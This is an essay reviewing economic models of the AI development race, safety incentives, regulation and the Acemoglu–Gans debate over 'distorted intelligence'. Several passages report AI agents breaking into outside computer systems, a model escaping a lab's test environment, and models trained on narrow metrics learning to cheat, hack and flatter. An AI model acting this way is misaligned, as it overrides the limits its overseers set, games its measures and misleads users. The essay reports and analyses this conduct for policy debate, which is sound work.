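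Funding safety research may not be enough to end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public institutions, rises steadily. The companies may settle into pacing, in which the leader moves a certain distance past the threshold and then waits, or they may both race at full speed. Racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by slowing down alone, even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the companies can move.

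Each company's expectations about the other therefore matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a study of this kind of race by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their AI can do, and that a high enough risk of disaster rules out racing forever. The first finding is an argument for putting outside evaluators inside the labs, even if they never find anything alarming, because a lab that can confirm its rival has stopped has less reason to hurry.

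More competition could improve or reduce safety, depending on whether it is among AI developers or among the companies that use their models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites work showing that when an industry splits the same resources among more developers, it spends more of them on speed. This finding is a problem for Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, who want antitrust action partly so that companies with other business models can grow. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among the companies that use an AI model generally leads its developer to invest more in safety. Those companies bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. Breaking up a frontier lab and encouraging more companies to build products on its models might therefore have opposite effects on safety.

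Governments could also penalize unsafe work. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines increase safety spending without using public money, though they may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies do not slow adoption, but they need funding. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) recommends rewarding careful developers when nobody knows how risky a technology is, since effective punishment might suppress fast development that was harmless. If the risk is clearly high, strong penalties are better.

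### Adopting a technology that may do lasting harm

There is a case for going slowly even without a race. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a technology that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. The paper gives the example of schools, which might be unable to withdraw language models even after learning that the models harm pupils.

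Let O and N be what a sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ (rho) the rate at which society discounts the future. Let b be the believed probability that a disaster is coming, h the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and k the chance that the sector would be stuck. D is the yearly damage, as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

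$$N - O \;>\; b\,h\,k\left[\frac{O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(D-1)\,N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck: the old output the sector gives up, plus the damage it suffers beyond what the new technology produces. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so b falls. Meanwhile the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, and eventually every sector should switch.

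Acemoglu and Lensman's example sets h at 5 percent and k at one half, lets D range from 1 to 5, and starts b at 20 percent. After 20 quiet years, b falls to about 8 percent. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the safest sectors should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, the safest should switch after about 9 years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60.

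A better technology can be a reason to delay adoption longer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster progress would also make a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is always smaller than what the technology produces, faster progress instead justifies faster adoption.

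These dates are not much use as a timetable. With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 3.8 percent, permanent damage counts in the model as 500 times its current yearly amount. More than a billion people already use AI, too. The model's advice about regulation is more reliable. Companies switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the harm, and a single tax on all uses of AI would delay them but leave them switching in the wrong order. Social media companies, for instance, might profit from AI that floods a democracy with disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman would ban AI from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

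They also assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024) instead thinks that many harms appear only in use, and models this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Suppose AI would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, but there is a 40 percent chance that it also does $30 billion of damage a year. A year of full use loses $2 billion on average, but people learn from it whether AI is harmful. They stop using AI if it is, and otherwise (a 60 percent chance) gain $10 billion in the second year. The expected gain over the two years is $4 billion. If nobody can stop using AI after the first year, there is instead an expected loss of $4 billion.

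Both sides' arguments therefore depend on whether society can reverse a decision to use AI. It probably can withdraw a bad tool for tutoring or hiring, though with some losses. The harm would be much harder to undo if an AI had taken control of important computer networks or helped someone release a new virus. For such harms, Gans's argument supports careful tests much more than wide use.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It finds that a regulator who does not know what a company knows, or exactly what it wants, gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period that changes as evidence arrives. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. Of the policies with this guarantee,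 the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

This result gives a theoretical basis for limits like those some lab leaders called for in 2026, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it still holds when delay also gives more time for safety research. But their model has one company and one regulator, and it leaves out a rival country, which is the main reason governments are reluctant to set such a limit.

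### Speeding up protection relative to danger

The safety field has its own proposal for choosing the direction of technology, called differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version in which governments might delay advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety.

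The aim is to develop protections before the dangers they guard against. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is four years away and a reliable way to control it is six years away. Doubling the speed of the safety research would produce the control method in three years, a year before the danger. But if that research also made AI more useful and sped up its development by a third, the dangerous AI would arrive in three years too, eliminating the lead. Safety research does sometimes have this side effect. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into products that people wanted to buy.

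*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concedes that countries may never coordinate well enough to delay every dangerous technology. It argues that delaying advanced AI by a year could still be worthwhile, since AI is probably the biggest of these risks. It does not recommend waiting centuries, because each further year of safety research would help less than the one before, and some other dangerous technology might arrive in the meantime.

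Directed technical change, which explains what inventors will work on, fits quite well with differential technological development, which is advice about what they should work on. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In these models, as people grow richer, they care more about staying alive and less about buying more things, and research shifts toward safety.

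One of these models gives a reason to speed up growth. Suppose a society faces a 1 percent risk of destruction each year until it is rich enough to pay for full protection, which takes 50 years. Its total risk is about 39 percent. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5 percent but cut the wait to 30 years, the total would be about 36 percent. This argument holds only if safety depends mainly on money. If it depends on years of experiments with AI models, growing richer sooner will not help much.

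Directed technical change also helps explain which safety work the market will do on its own. A bank will not buy an AI agent that loses its customers' money, however capable the agent is, so everyday reliability and capability are complements. Inventors therefore have a reason to work on whichever lags behind, as they do in the model of clean and dirty technology when users need both. Labs have no similar market incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be their customers.

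Subsidies could fill that gap, but the theory suggests their effect would be limited if the two kinds of research are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, halving the cost of safety research raises the ratio of safety technology to other technology by 41 percent in the basic model. The theory also describes the long-run ratio, while someone who fears a catastrophe cares about which technology comes first. A subsidy that eventually produced the right mix could still come too late.

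### Superintelligence or distorted intelligence?

In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), an essay that ran in Oman Observer, Acemoglu argued that the debate focuses too much on AI with bad values and too little on the people who control AI. He asks readers to imagine that, in the year before AGI is invented, an organization called Corporation X controls the best AI, which is already very powerful but still does what it is told. If Corporation X wants to destroy democracy, it can do so even if its engineers have aligned the AI perfectly with their own goals. A second company with equally good AI would not necessarily restrain the first, and their rivalry might make both more ruthless.

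This is a good argument for controlling AI companies and against the very large subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' model, which makes the race safer by creating something like Corporation X. But it does not remove the later danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* made that complaint about an earlier article, accusing Acemoglu of reasoning that AI can't be dangerous in the future because it is dangerous now.

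The essay also assumes that AI will remain under human control until AGI arrives. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. Acemoglu returned to the subject that September in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, which blames the way the labs train their models. Social Europe republished the article as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*.

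Labs reward models for scoring well on simple measures, such as user approval or task completion. With enough of this training, a model learns to raise its score by whatever works, including cheating and flattery. Labs also retrain the whole model for each new skill, which Acemoglu suspects can unpredictably spoil its behavior elsewhere. He calls the result distorted intelligence and compares today's models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes. He wants measures that are harder to cheat on and models that work only in clearly defined domains, such as law. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape human control.

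Gans replied that the models are "super AND distorted", and that the safety field has always feared this combination. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI is given the goal of making paperclips and pursues it at humanity's expense. That AI is dangerous because somebody gave it a poor measure of success and because it is very good at achieving it. Gans is right, and Acemoglu has now rediscovered half of the problem he dismissed in 2024.

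Gans objects more strongly to the remedy. If governments had confined AI to safe domains from the start, he says, most people would never have used it, and start-ups like his own would not exist. He thinks society can deal with AI's flaws as they appear, because it has learned to live with people's flaws.

The comparison with people is weak on capability. A dishonest clerk can steal from one employer, and the police can arrest him. If an AI model cheats once in every 10,000 tasks, and a million copies each do 100 tasks a day, there will be 10,000 incidents a day. If the copies share a flaw, they may all fail in the same situation. More capability also makes each failure worse, since a model's willingness to hack doesn't matter much until it is good at hacking.

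Better measures would make a harmful act less likely, but the damage from each one would keep growing with the AI model's power. Acemoglu should find this hard to dispute, because his own economic model with Lensman assumes that a more powerful technology does more damage. Labs might therefore need to limit the speed of development as well as correct its direction.

A rule about what customers may do with AI would also not have covered the unreleased model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Acemoglu's proposal would let a company build its legal assistant on a general model and use only part of what the model can do, but the lab would still have trained the general model.

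### Does redirecting AI make it safer?

Even if Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are right about work, the policies they propose would mostly not make AI safer, since a helpful assistant can run on a dangerous model, and a program that replaces parcel sorters may be no threat to anyone. A subsidy that made hospitals buy more AI for their nurses would add to the frontier labs' revenue, some of which would probably fund more powerful models. In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, Acemoglu adds rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons to familiar proposals such as antitrust action. Only the weapons rules deal directly with a catastrophic use, and none of the proposals limits how capable AI becomes.

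The goals of helping workers and making AI safer partly overlap. Tools that show their reasoning and leave decisions to a person would help many workers and make it easier to notice when an AI is misbehaving. Governments could support both goals by requiring such tools in their purchasing contracts, but this would not keep a lab from training a more autonomous model for other customers or for its own research.

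Timing is a more serious problem. Makers of machinery took about two years to respond to a change in wages. If Congress needed two years to reform the tax code and AI companies reacted as quickly as machinery makers, the effects would begin in about four years. The lab leaders who called for a slowdown in 2026 were worried about the next year. Rules about chips or training can take effect much sooner. The tax reform may still be a good idea, but it belongs in a plan for jobs, or in a safety plan for people who expect the dangerous period to be decades away.

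National rivalry limits what one country can do. Jensen and colleagues note that governments may regulate too little because each wants its own companies to win. Faivre and Cen list relocation and lobbying among the weaknesses of AI taxes, and warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on as before. Irwin and colleagues note that the leading AI powers might veto a token tax. A small country's ban on large training runs would be mostly symbolic, but the United States is home to most of the leading labs and controls much of the chip supply, so its choices would change the race for everyone, even without binding China.

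Strategists who assume the race can't be changed are likely to help their favorite lab win, which may increase the risk in Jensen and colleagues' model. They may also overlook easier ways to change the race, such as letting rivals agree on safety delays without breaking antitrust law, or making each lab's progress visible to the others. If enough people inside the labs and governments believe that slowing down is impossible, nobody will prepare the rules and inspections needed to do it.

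### Planning under each belief

The right plan depends on what a strategist thinks policy can change.

| Belief | What to do more of | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the race | Cheap safety methods that a hurried lab will use; defenses against AI accidents and misuse | Campaigns that slow only the careful labs |
| Policy can change the prize and the penalties | Audits, fines, profit sharing, legal room for joint delays | Small subsidies to a favored lab |
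| A government can set the pace | Adaptive speed limits, chip rules, talks with rival countries | Winning time without a plan for using it |
| Policy can change only how people use AI | Limits on dangerous uses, purchasing rules that keep people in charge | Counting better jobs as protection from catastrophe |

If nobody can change the race, safety methods have to add little expense or delay. A lab that is a month behind might use a method that adds 2 percent to the cost of training, but not one that takes six months. In the terms of Jensen and colleagues' model, researchers would try to lower θ, so that a lab gives up less safety for each gain in performance. They would also prepare for labs that ignore their methods, for example by strengthening computer networks and disease surveillance.

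If a government can set the pace, slow and thorough research becomes more valuable. A project that needs two years is nearly worthless if the dangerous model arrives in one, but it may be the best use of money if a law delays that model by 18 months. Strategists should decide in advance what evidence would justify lifting the limit, since companies with idle data centers will press to have it lifted early.

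Few people can be sure which belief is right, but they can choose a strategy without being sure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can either fund safety research that will certainly lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, or campaign for a binding limit on the pace of AI development that would lower it by 3 points. If the campaign fails, it may persuade only the most careful lab to slow down, which adds 0.1 points to the risk. The campaign is the better choice if it has more than about a 10 percent chance of success. A strategist can therefore expect the race to continue and still have good reason to spend money on changing it.
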